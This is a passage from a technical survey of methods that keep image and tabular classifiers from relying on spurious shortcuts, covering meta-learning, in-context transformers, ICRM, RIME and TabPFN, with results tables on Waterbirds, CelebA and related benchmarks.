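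A year before SPUME, *Learning Unbiased Classifiers from Biased Data with Meta-Learning* (Ragonesi, Morerio and Murino, 2023) used the network's own mistakes to find images that break a shortcut. *Addressing Dataset Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Ragonesi, 2021) describes training an ordinary network until it gets 85% of the training images right, then treating the other 15% as the presumed exceptions. The inner step trains on both subsets, giving extra weight to the exceptions. The outer step tests the updated network on blends of one image from each subset. Accuracy on the Waterbirds minority images was 86.9%, compared with 72.6% for ERM. The method requires no captions, but the exceptions also include images that are hard for other reasons.

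Two later developments suggest that the episodes may be unnecessary. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) keeps the split and the blended images but drops the inner and outer steps. Instead, a small network learns to blend each pair so that the result is hard to classify.

The creators of SPUME went further. NeuronTune uses neither captions nor episodes. It takes a trained network and examines each neuron $i$ in the layer before the final one, comparing its typical activation on images of class $y$ that the network gets wrong with its activation on those it gets right:

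$$\delta_i^y=\text{median}_{\text{wrong}}-\text{median}_{\text{right}}$$

A neuron that responds strongly to misclassified waterbirds but weakly to correctly classified ones is probably detecting something that misleads the network, such as a land background. NeuronTune sets a neuron to zero if its $\delta_i^y$ is positive for any class, and retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
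|---|---|---|
| SPUME | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, neurons examined on training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |

NeuronTune also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.9% to 37.3%, with a small network trained on ImageNet-9. It is better than SPUME on Waterbirds and somewhat worse on CelebA, but the comparison is loose because the ERM baselines differ. For the last row, Zheng and colleagues took the mistakes from the training images instead of the default validation images, and most of the advantage over ERM disappeared. They suggest that the network may have memorized patterns in the training set, which leaves few informative mistakes.

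Much of the newer work also uses the model's own behavior to select images. Parast and colleagues keep the support and query sets but fill the query set with validation images that are difficult for the classifier (described in a later section). *ProME* (2026) looks for images that are close to the wrong class's prototype. It also warns that published scores in this field come from different protocols, so differences of a few points don't justify ranking one method above another.

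Detected attributes are still useful for identifying the shortcut. *Say My Name* (2024) captions images representative of what a trained model has learned for a class, then ranks the recurring keywords to give the bias a name that a person can check. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses a pretrained model to detect the misleading attribute and then edits it in the image, producing new examples that break the correlation. SPUME can't produce new examples, so it has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to choose from, however often it draws them.

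## In-context learners trained on one task and on many

SPUME and the methods that hold out environments each produce one classifier for one task. An in-context learner takes new labelled examples as input for every task, so after enough training episodes it might learn to avoid whatever shortcut those examples contain. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether training a transformer on suitable episodes could replace a hand-designed robust algorithm such as GroupDRO, first with episodes built from a single task and then with episodes built from many.

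### A transformer that ignores its examples

The transformer has 80 million parameters and reads sequences of image embeddings and labels. A frozen image network, DINOv2, produces the embeddings by turning each Waterbirds picture into a list of 768 numbers. Each training sequence has 512 labelled examples, half of them waterbirds. In each class, 10% of the images have the wrong background, so each minority group has about 25 images per sequence. The transformer predicts every label from the examples before it, and training uses two million sequences.

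In the tests, the context came from the training set and the query from a test set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four examples in the context and 84.8% with 512, whereas a network that learned from its context should have improved with more examples. This network used in-weights learning instead, because "waterbird" had the same meaning in every sequence. It was also considerably more accurate on the majority groups, which suggests that the rule stored in its weights relied partly on the background.

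### Shuffling the inputs

Harutyunyan and colleagues make the context necessary by shuffling the 768 positions of the embedding differently for each sequence, using the same shuffle for all images within a sequence. A position that responds to webbed feet in one sequence might respond to foliage in the next, so the network has to work out from the labelled examples which positions matter. They first tried random rotations, which mix the positions instead of reordering them. But generating a new rotation for every sequence was too slow, and when they drew from a fixed set of 10,000 rotations instead, the network could partly memorize the resulting sequences.

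With shuffling, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% at four examples to 92.6% at 512. The low accuracy at four examples is a good sign, because it means the network no longer started with the task already learned. A gap of about five points remained between the majority groups and the worst group.

### A balanced query after every example

Shuffling does not discourage use of the background, because the query still comes from the same pool as the context. This is design A from the section on query design. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the balanced queries of design B.

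Balancing only the last item of each sequence is not enough, because the transformer also predicts the labels of all the earlier examples, where the background still helps. When the researchers tried this, the network became much more robust with the full number of context examples, but with fewer examples it did about as badly as before. It had learned to ignore the background only at the last position, where training penalized using it. Scoring only the last prediction would fix this, but training would be slow because each long sequence would provide only one prediction to learn from.

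Their solution inserts a balanced query $q_i$ after every context example:

$$x_1,\,y_1,\,q_1,\;\;x_2,\,y_2,\,q_2,\;\;\dots,\;\;x_n,\,y_n,\,q_n$$

Only the predictions for the queries count toward the loss. An attention mask, which controls what each item in a sequence can read, hides every query from all the other items. With the items numbered from 1 to $3n$, item $i$ can read item $j$ if $M_{ij}=1$:

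$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i<j\\ 0 & \text{if } i>j \text{ and } j \text{ is a multiple of } 3\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second line hides the queries, which are every third item, so $q_3$ can attend to three labelled examples and itself, but not to $q_1$ or $q_2$. The position numbers also skip the queries, so $q_1$ and $x_2$ have the same number. A single pass through the network is then equivalent to 512 separate tests, with contexts of one to 512 examples.

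Drawing the balanced queries takes background labels, but once trained, this version of the transformer needs only ordinary labels in its context.

### Waterbirds-severe

On ordinary Waterbirds, adding the balanced queries did not improve on shuffling alone. Worst-group accuracy was 92.0% with them and 92.6% without. This is because DINOv2 represents objects much better than backgrounds. A linear classifier trained on 512 of its embeddings identifies the kind of bird about 95% of the time but the background only about 65%. For ResNet-50, an older image network, the figures are about 85% and 81%.

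Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe. They took a fixed vector as long as the average embedding, added it to the embedding of every image with one background, and subtracted it from the embedding of every image with the other. A linear classifier can then identify the background perfectly.

They compared the transformers with three standard methods that learn from the same contexts: ERM, GroupDRO, and 1-nearest-neighbor (1-NN), which copies the label of the most similar context example. They also ran the comparison on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 context examples.

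| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary sequences | 84.8% | 82.0% | 26.2% | 84.1% |
| Transformer, shuffling only | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Transformer, balanced queries only | 86.9% | 82.1% | 27.5% | 86.9% |
| Transformer, both | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| 1-NN | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 86.5% |
| ERM | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% | 87.6% |
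| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 87.2% |

The most convincing result is on CelebA, with no artificial vector in the data. Neither remedy alone improved worst-group accuracy, but together they raised it by 42 points and beat GroupDRO by seven points. SPUME's 86.0% on CelebA isn't comparable, because each learner here has only 512 examples, about 26 of them blond men. A larger transformer with 120 million parameters did worse, at 55.5%, and its results varied a lot between runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect the cause was the training settings, which they had tuned for the smaller network. On MultiNLI, the best methods are within a point of each other. The transformer with both remedies already reached 85.8% with two examples, so this dataset is a poor test of learning from context.

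### How much the transformer knew beforehand

The results for short contexts show where some of the transformer's advantage comes from. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds-severe:

| Context examples | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, both remedies | 61.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| ERM | 6.8% | 1.9% | 35.3% | 45.8% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 7.4% | 2.8% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 86.9% |

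A context of 16 images has eight per class, and 10% of eight is less than one, so most or all of these contexts probably contain no image that breaks the shortcut. Without such an image, a context can't show that the background is unreliable, so ERM and GroupDRO rely on the background and misclassify almost every minority image. The transformer classifies three quarters of its worst group correctly, so it must have learned during meta-training not to rely on the background.

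The comparison is uneven because the transformer was trained on two million sequences drawn from the whole training set, while each competing method had only the context. GroupDRO trained on the whole training set of ordinary Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, about the same as the transformer. Someone who has this dataset and its background labels would therefore gain little by training an in-context learner instead. The experiment matters more as a test of whether robustness learned on one task carries over to another.

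### Failure on other shortcuts

Harutyunyan and colleagues took the transformer trained on ordinary Waterbirds with both remedies and tested it on other tasks without further training.

| Test | Overall accuracy | Minority or worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two labels swapped | about 2 points lower than before | about 5 points lower than before |
| Pairs of bird species, no planted shortcut | 99.7% | |
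| Pairs of amphibian and mammal categories, no planted shortcut | 98.5% | |
| Waterbirds-severe | 50% | 0% |
| Predict the background, with the bird as the shortcut | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Predict the background, with balanced contexts | 58.5% | 41.3% |

The transformer had clearly learned to use its context. It coped with swapped labels even though the labels never changed meaning during training, and it could distinguish animal categories that were not in its training data. But it failed whenever the context contained a different shortcut. In Waterbirds-severe, the shortcut is still the background but is encoded differently in the embedding. There the transformer got every majority image right and every minority image wrong, as a classifier that uses only the background would.

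When the task is to predict the background, the bird becomes the shortcut. A learner that classified by the bird regardless of the labels in its context would get 50% accuracy overall and 0% on the minority groups. The transformer's results are close to that, so it still relied on the bird.

The low score on the balanced version of that task is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a linear classifier can identify the background from these embeddings only about 65% of the time. A probing experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues is more informative. They ran 1,024 sequences through the transformer and recorded its internal representation of the final query at several layers. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the background from half of these recordings and tested them on the other half. The background became harder to identify from layer to layer in the transformer with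 both remedies, but not in the naively trained one. They conclude that the transformer with both remedies had learned to ignore this particular shortcut.

It's not obvious how a network could do that, because every sequence shuffles its inputs, so the network can't simply ignore certain positions. In one check, the researchers rotated the embeddings at random in each test sequence to see whether the network was recognizing shuffled versions of a memorized dataset. The results hardly changed. A rotation scrambles the individual positions but preserves the distances and angles between images, so the network probably recognizes the background by some geometric property that rotation doesn't change.

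One such property is how far apart the two backgrounds are compared with the two kinds of bird. The bird seems to be the more prominent difference in ordinary DINOv2 embeddings, so a network could do well just by following whichever difference is most prominent. The background is the most prominent difference in Waterbirds-severe, where the same rule would produce the observed 100% and 0%. The experiments don't establish whether the network learned this rule or one more specific to the Waterbirds background, but neither would be a general method for avoiding shortcuts.

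### Grafting shortcuts between species

Few datasets contain the variety of shortcuts that a more general learner would need, so Harutyunyan and colleagues made their own from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted into 5,089 categories. They kept the 239 categories with at least 500 images and set aside 48 for testing, including all the amphibians and mammals. The other 191 can form 18,145 pairs, each of which is a small classification task.

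They create the shortcut by grafting, which copies part of one animal's embedding onto another's. Take a context of 200 frogs and 200 newts (an example for illustration, since amphibians appear only in the tests), and suppose the procedure selects 100 of the 768 positions:

1. For 20 of the frogs, replace the values at those 100 positions with values from randomly chosen newts.
2. For 20 of the newts, replace them with values from frogs.
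3. In the queries, do the same to half of each class.

The 100 positions then match the label in 90% of the context examples but only half of the queries, which makes them a shortcut under design B. The other 668 positions always come from the correct animal. Each sequence has new categories and a new set of 0 to 199 grafted positions. The researchers trained the same transformer on four million such sequences, each with 400 context examples.

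They also added two techniques. In the first, each context example's label also includes the example's shortcut value. This gives the learner the same information that GroupDRO uses, but someone must then annotate the shortcut in every new context. In the second, a quarter of the queries are copies of earlier context examples, so the network can answer by finding the match and repeating its label. This encourages induction heads, transformer mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. With these repeats, training typically got past its initial plateau in about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000.

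The next table gives the results for transformers trained on iNaturalist. The first column of figures is minority accuracy on the held-out categories with 400 context examples. The other columns are worst-group accuracies with 256 context examples. All the transformers except the first have shuffled inputs.

| Method | Held-out categories | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced queries, no shuffling | 94.9% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
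| Ordinary sequences | 98.2% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced queries | 98.6% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Balanced queries, repeats | 98.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Balanced queries, group labels | 99.0% | 91.0% | 0.4% |
| Balanced queries, repeats, group labels | 99.1% | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| 1-NN | 98.8% | 92.0% | 61.7% |
| ERM | 98.4% | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 99.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |

Both the learner and ERM make almost no errors on the held-out categories. The grafted positions are wrong in 10% of the context examples and the remaining positions are never wrong, so ordinary training should already favor the core features. The test shows that the transformer can handle unfamiliar animals, but it is too easy to show much about robustness.

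Ordinary Waterbirds is a more interesting case because the transformer had never trained on it and nobody had grafted its shortcut. The best version of the transformer scored 92.2%, about the same as one trained on Waterbirds itself. Group labels and repeats each added about a point, no more than the typical variation between runs, and together they added two. However, 1-NN scored 92.0% with no meta-training. With these embeddings, copying the label of the most similar image is almost enough to solve Waterbirds, so the transformer's success is only weak evidence that it had learned to avoid shortcuts.

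### Where the grafting stops helping

On Waterbirds-severe, every version with shuffled inputs misclassified nearly all of its worst group. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the length of the added vector to find the point of failure. The best version did well until the vector reached about 40% of the average length of an embedding. They plotted results at intermediate lengths only for the transformer, so it isn't clear whether GroupDRO or even 1-NN would have done better at those lengths.

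They suggest that the transformer had specialized in grafted shortcuts. A grafted shortcut covers 13% of the positions on average and at most 26%, so most of the embedding was reliable in every training sequence. Its values come from real animals, so it can never be much stronger than an ordinary feature. The vector in Waterbirds-severe, by contrast, is spread over the whole embedding and moves the two backgrounds apart by twice the average embedding's length. A learner that had learned to rely on whatever most of the embedding indicates would follow that vector.

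The versions without shuffling failed less badly, and Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that a network with fixed positions stores in its weights how DINOv2 normally represents animals, so an unfamiliar vector has less influence, whereas a network with shuffled inputs has to rely on the context alone, where the vector is the clearest pattern. If so, shuffling makes the learner more general but also easier to mislead.

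Training on many tasks therefore extended the robustness to new categories and to moderately strong shortcuts of a new kind, but not to very strong ones. The researchers planted shortcuts in only one way, and haven't tested whether a mixture of methods and strengths might do better. Their results fit earlier work they cite on linear regression, in which transformers trained on too few tasks treated every new task as if it came from the training set.

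### Adapting to the environment instead

The methods so far aim to ignore the shortcut. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) instead train a transformer to recognize its environment from the context and adapt to it. They argue that methods that discard everything specific to an environment lose too much useful information. In the survey *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe the two aims as converses. An adaptive model turns the context $c$ into parameters $\theta(c)$ and predicts with $f(x;\theta(c))$, while an invariant model uses the same predictor everywhere.

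The method of Gupta and colleagues is called in-context risk minimization (ICRM). Each training sequence contains images from a single environment, and the transformer predicts the label of each image from that image and the ones before it:

$$\min_h\ \sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(h(x_j;\,x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),\,y_j\big)$$

These contexts, unlike Harutyunyan's, contain no labels. After training, images arrive one at a time from a new environment, and each becomes context for the next. For example, a handwritten vertical stroke could be the digit 1 or a lowercase L, and other characters by the same writer can help determine which it is.

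Because the context and the query always come from the same environment, ICRM follows design A and rewards the use of any cue that is reliable within an environment. In the two-feature example from the section on query design, a learner could find the shortcut's direction even without labels. The two features agree in 86% of images in environments where the shortcut follows the label, and in 14% of images in environments where it is reversed. With nine unlabeled images, a learner can tell these environments apart with about one error in 240 tries. An ideal adaptive learner can then use the shortcut and gain five points over one that ignores it.

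The disadvantage appears in a new kind of environment, such as one where the shortcut is unrelated to the label, so the two features agree in half of the images. A learner trained on only the two original kinds will usually treat this environment as whichever kind fits slightly better and follow the shortcut, which is now no better than guessing.

Gupta and colleagues prove that, with no context, the best possible ICRM predictor is the same as ERM's. They also prove that as the context grows, it approaches the best predictor for the current environment, provided the context eventually reveals what matters about that environment. Their guarantee for new environments assumes the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Unlabeled images can then reveal two clusters but not which cluster is which class, so the learner has to match clusters to classes using the most similar training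 environment. The guarantee covers a new environment only if that environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped. A reversed shortcut strong enough to determine the clusters could violate this condition.

They also argue that context can help a model find a stable rule that ERM misses. In their example, an outcome depends on one measurement and on the environment's average of another:

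$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon$$

ERM gets only the individual values $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it uses $x_2$ as a rough substitute for the average $\mu_2^e$. This distorts the weight on $x_1$ if the two measurements are correlated. Suppose $\alpha=\beta=1$, the measurements have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of $x_2$ is between environments, and $x_1$ has the same average in every environment. ERM then gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.67. A model that receives the environment averages learns the correct weight of 1.

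### What the context contributed

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on six image datasets. The table gives average accuracy in environments absent from training. For the last column, they trained ICRM on sequences that mixed images from different environments.

| Dataset | What varies | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 images | Mixed training, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
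| Rotated MNIST | Angle | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR10-C | Image corruption | 66.1% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 58.9% | 57.4% | 60.5% | 57.8% |

The handwriting results are consistent with adaptation. With no context, ICRM did about as well as ERM, and 25 images from the new writer raised its accuracy to 87.2%. Accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.8% to 70.6% with 100 images. Training on sequences that mixed images from different writers removed most of the benefit, so the transformer was using information about the writer.

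On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumors, ICRM beat ERM by 23 points without context at test time, and adding context lowered its accuracy slightly. Mixed training worked equally well. The gain therefore didn't come from adapting to the new hospital. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context helps the network learn features that ERM doesn't. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the gain, since the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%. ERM's result also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 7.8 points. A much simpler method, which recomputes the network's normalization statistics on the test images, reached 89.9% with 100 images.

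ICRM was also not the best method on every dataset. On CIFAR10-C, Mixup, which trains on blends of images, scored 72.8%, and Fish, which rewards agreement between the gradients of different environments, scored 72.3%.

Adding labels to the context made little difference to average accuracy, but on handwriting it raised the lowest accuracy for any writer from 70.6% to 74.9%. Most deployments would not have these labels for a new environment.

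Gupta and colleagues also probed ICRM's internal representation with a linear classifier, which could identify the writer of a training image, out of 262 writers, up to 75% of the time and the angle of rotation 98% of the time. ICRM thus kept information about the environment in an easily usable form, whereas Harutyunyan's network removed information about the background as it processed a query.

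None of the six datasets reverses a known shortcut. Gupta and colleagues leave such changes to future work and warn that in-context learners might adapt to harmful spurious correlations that predict well in some environments. Their good results on handwriting are therefore not evidence that ICRM would do well on Waterbirds, where the shortcut fails for individual images within the same collection. *Entangled by Design* (2026) proves that transformers that read tables fail in a related way, following the wrong signal when a hidden common cause has contaminated the context.

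### When adapting is the better choice

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that adapting to context helps only if the context adds information that the query doesn't already provide. If a single image is enough to identify the environment, more images from the same environment are redundant. In the paper's toy example, a model needed more samples to distinguish environments that were more alike.

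*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compares a predictor that uses the context directly with a method that uses it only to decide which inputs to use. In one set of simulations, the training environments covered the kinds of change in the test, and there were no irrelevant inputs. The contextual predictor was always more accurate, whether there were eight or 100 observations per environment and five or 50 training environments per kind of change. The paper identifies irrelevant inputs and changes outside the training range as the two problems for contextual prediction. The second arises in the two-feature example, where the learner was tested in an environment unlike any in its training.

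A learner could limit that damage by checking whether its environment is familiar. The context-aware model in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* detected unfamiliar environments better than its baseline did. At test time, a system could therefore use the context-aware model in environments that resemble the training ones and switch to a model that ignores context in the rest.

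## RIME: shortcuts shared by all the training tasks

The grafting experiments gave every episode a new shortcut. In practice, the tasks may change while the shortcut stays the same. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a learner to diagnose dozens of conditions, each from a few labelled scans. Every scanner leaves a faint trace in its images, and one hospital treats most of the serious cases, so the trace from its scanner predicts illness in every task. Like the watermark in the section on query design, the trace predicts the label in both the support and query sets, so comparing them can't reveal it.

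Adding more tasks doesn't remove such a shortcut and may create others. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, compared networks trained on one task with networks trained on several at once. They used synthetic data, so they knew which features were relevant to each task and could measure how strongly the predictions responded to the irrelevant ones. Irrelevant features accounted for 13% of the total response in single-task training and 25% in joint training. The tasks' labels were correlated in the training data, which is the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem on task confounders.

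McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, proposes RIME (Robustly Informed Meta-Learning), a method for shortcuts that all the training tasks share. RIME needs the shortcut's value for every training example, such as the hospital that a scan came from, and doesn't try to detect the shortcut itself. McConnell also argues that giving a learner extra knowledge about its task can make it rely more on the shortcut.

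### When task knowledge helps

RIME builds on the Informed Neural Process, a method from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations* (2024). A neural process is a network that condenses the support set into a summary and then predicts a probability distribution for each query. The informed version adds knowledge about the task to the summary. For example, a learner predicting a day's temperatures from a few early measurements might also get a two-sentence weather forecast. In a test with five unfamiliar bird species and one labelled photograph of each, adding text descriptions raised accuracy from 82.2% to 89.1%.

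Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that true knowledge can't make an ideal predictor worse on average, assuming that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In one of their experiments, this assumption didn't hold and knowledge made predictions worse. Each task was a curve $ax+\sin(bx)$, and the knowledge was the value of either $a$ or $b$. The two values were correlated in training but independent in the test. With a training correlation of 0.85 and no support examples, knowledge lowered the log-likelihood (higher is better) from −322 to −796. With no correlation in training, knowledge raised it from −209 to −139. The network trained on correlated values had apparently learned to guess one value from the other.

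### How knowledge can expose the shortcut

McConnell's argument concerns a shortcut in the input. Its starting point is the family of distributions that Puli and colleagues study for a single task, in which only the middle factor changes:

$$p_e(y,z,x)=p(y)\,p_e(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid y,z)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $z$ the shortcut, $x$ the input and $e$ the environment. Puli and colleagues call the shortcut a "nuisance" and call this a nuisance-varying family.

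McConnell adds the task to the causal diagram. The task, the label and the shortcut all influence the input, directly or through one another. If the label and the shortcut are independent, knowing the task helps the learner infer the shortcut only once it has the input, but then it can help a lot. For example, a slight haze over the lungs in a scan could come from a disease or from the scanner. A learner that knows the task is to find broken ribs can attribute the haze to the scanner and identify the hospital with more confidence. If most patients with broken ribs in the training data came from that hospital, the learner becomes more likely to diagnose a broken rib. This better estimate of the shortcut is useful until the link between the hospital and broken ribs changes.

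### An example with two noisy inputs

McConnell's example adapts the two noisy measurements that Puli and colleagues use:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(3y-z,\;9),\qquad x_2\sim\mathcal N(3y+z,\;0.01)$$

As before, the sum does not contain the shortcut. It equals $6y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 3, whereas the second input has a noise level of only 0.1. A learner that knows how the shortcut usually relates to the label can therefore learn far more about the label from the second input than from the sum.

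The size of the temptation depends on how the label and the shortcut vary. Suppose, as in a version by Puli and colleagues, that the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the shortcut has a variance of 1 and averages $e$ for label 1 and $-e$ for label 0. Training takes place at $e=0.5$. The best predictors then have these accuracies (the middle row is approximate):

| Predictor | Weight of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=-0.9$ | $e=-2$ |
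|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the training data | 7.0 | 98.7% | 83.6% | 50% |
| Best after balancing label and shortcut | 4.6 | 98.5% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Sum of the inputs | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Ignoring the shortcut lowers accuracy in training by almost 15 points. At $e=-0.9$ the sum is hardly more accurate than the predictor fitted to the training data. That predictor is badly overconfident, though, and has a log loss of 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the sum. The sum's accuracy advantage becomes large only when the shortcut reverses more strongly. Balancing the data alone helps only a little.

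### Reweighting and a penalty

RIME therefore uses two remedies, both of which come from Puli and colleagues' single-task method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD). The first gives each training example the weight

$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}$$

Suppose half of the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill patients but only 10% of the healthy ones come from hospital A. An ill patient from A gets a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$, and an ill patient from B gets $0.5/0.1=5$. After weighting, each hospital contributes equally to both classes, so the hospital no longer predicts illness.

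The second remedy is a penalty on what the network's representation $r(x)$ reveals about the shortcut. RIME's version can be written as

$$\max\ \mathbb E_{\perp}\big[\log p(y\mid r(x),S,k)\big]-\lambda\, I_{\perp}\big(k,\,r(x),\,y;\;z\big)$$

where $S$ is the support set, $k$ is the task knowledge, and $\perp$ marks the reweighted data. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the items before the semicolon reveal about $z$ when taken together, and it is zero if they reveal nothing. The label belongs in the penalty because a representation can hide the shortcut until someone combines it with the label. With $x_2$ and $y$, for instance, anyone can recover $z$ almost exactly as $x_2-3y$. The same reasoning applies to task knowledge, which NuRD doesn't have and RIME adds.

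In the first stage of training, RIME estimates the weights, using cross-validation to keep a network that has memorized the examples from distorting the estimates. It then resamples each task's 100 points in proportion to their weights to get 1,000 points. In the second stage, it trains the predictor together with a critic, a second network trained to distinguish real shortcut values from shuffled ones. If the critic succeeds, the representation still contains the shortcut and the penalty rises. RIME updates the critic eight times for every predictor update.

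For a single task, Puli and colleagues prove that a representation satisfying their independence condition never does worse, in any environment of the family, than predicting without the input. Among such representations, the one most informative about the label on balanced data is the best in every environment at once. They tested NuRD on data where the shortcut reversed between training and test:

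| Data | What stands in for the shortcut | Ordinary training | NuRD with reweighting | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy inputs | Its true value | 39% | 58% | 62% (sum of inputs) |
| Colored MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% | 75% (digit only) |
| Waterbirds, rebuilt | Border of the image | 66% | 83% | 90% (balanced training data) |
| Chest X-rays | Border of the image | 37% | 61% | |

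The first row uses $y$ where McConnell uses $3y$, so the core signal is weaker and relying on the shortcut does more damage. The X-ray experiment is closest to the hospital example. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from another, and the test reversed this. Nobody had to label the scanner, because the edge of an X-ray contains traces of it but no signs of pneumonia. The requirement for a labelled shortcut is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, at least when part of the image shows only the shortcut. An accuracy of 61% is still low for a choice between two equally common classes.

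### RIME on one task and on many

McConnell trained on synthetic data at $e=0.5$ and tested at $e=-0.9$, averaging ten runs, and did not use the reversed data to choose when to stop training. The measure is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Some losses are negative, probably because the models predict a probability density, which can exceed 1, so only the differences between losses are informative.

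In the first experiment, which had a single task, an ordinary neural process had a loss of −122 in the training environment and 126 in the reversed one. The number of support examples made no difference, as expected with only one task to learn. RIME's loss in the training environment was about −0.9, so it achieved little of the neural process's gain there.

The second experiment had many tasks, and the knowledge was the value of one task parameter. It also compared critics given different information. The table gives losses with 3 and 100 support examples.

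| Learner | Training environment, 3 → 100 examples | Reversed environment, 3 → 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neural process, no knowledge | −64.8 → −70.4 | 205 → 143 |
| Informed Neural Process | −104 → −114 | 288 → 105 |
| RIME, no knowledge | 32.1 → 32.9 | 43.8 → 43.9 |
| RIME with knowledge, critic without it | 20.7 → 20.9 | 51.5 → 51.6 |
| RIME with knowledge, critic also has it | 16.9 → 15.9 | 40.8 → 41.2 |
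| RIME with knowledge, critic has the task summary | 20.7 → 9.3 | 58.2 → 39.3 |
| RIME with the optimal representation, no knowledge | 33.4 → 33.4 | 32.9 → 32.9 |

Without RIME, knowledge always helped in the training environment. In the reversed environment, it raised the loss by 83 with three support examples and by 22 with five, as McConnell's argument predicts. But with ten examples it lowered the loss slightly, from 162 to 154, and with more it clearly helped. The harm may have been limited to very small support sets because the support examples also came from the reversed environment, and the model can learn from enough of them that the old link no longer holds.

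The comparison between critics is better evidence for the causal argument. When RIME's predictor received the knowledge but its critic didn't, the loss in the reversed environment was about 8 points higher than without any knowledge, at every support set size. When the critic received it too, the loss was about 3 points lower than without any knowledge. The penalty apparently has to cover whatever the predictor could combine with the input to recover the shortcut. A critic that used the learned summary of the task instead of the knowledge did slightly better with 100 examples but much worse with three, and McConnell found its training less stable.

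RIME still didn't remove the shortcut completely. Its best-performing versions had much lower losses in the training environment than in the reversed one. The optimal representation (presumably the sum of the two inputs) had nearly the same loss in both, and the lowest loss of all in the reversed environment. Adding knowledge to this representation barely helped, so much of the benefit of knowledge elsewhere may have depended on parts of the input that also contained the shortcut.

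### What RIME requires

The evidence for RIME comes from one workshop paper, which tests it on synthetic data with a single known shortcut. McConnell uses scans from different hospitals as motivation but doesn't test on any. Real images may contain several shortcuts at once. For example, the single-task experiments in *MIMM-X* (2025) apply a similar penalty to chest X-rays and control for one artificial shortcut and two natural ones.

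Reweighting also requires every combination of label and shortcut to occur in the training data. If one hospital sent only ill patients, no weights could balance its data. If 1% of its patients were healthy, each of them would get a weight of 50 in a dataset with equal numbers of healthy and ill patients overall. A few unusual scans would then have a large effect on training.

The shortcut labels are needed only during meta-training. If the same scanners supply the images for a new disease, the learner can reuse the representation without anyone labelling the hospital again. This is a practical reason to treat a shared shortcut across many tasks at once. The benefit may not extend to a new scanner that leaves a different kind of trace, because the penalty covers only the labelled shortcut.

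## Synthetic tables with unreliable columns

A hospital might have to search old records for the shortcut labels that RIME needs, but a program that generates its own training data already has them. Tabular foundation models, which train mostly on generated data, are in-context learners for tables. One such table might be a bank's list of borrowers, with a column for income and a label for whether each borrower repaid. The labelled rows are the support set, and the unlabelled rows are the query set.

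### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

TabPFN is one of the best-known models of this type. For each of its training tables, a program draws a random structural causal model, a network in which each variable depends on its causes and some random noise. According to *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), the program then picks one variable as the table's label and some of the others as columns, and leaves out the rest. It produces each row by drawing fresh noise and working through the network from causes to effects. The versions of TabPFN in that study each trained on about 31 million tables.

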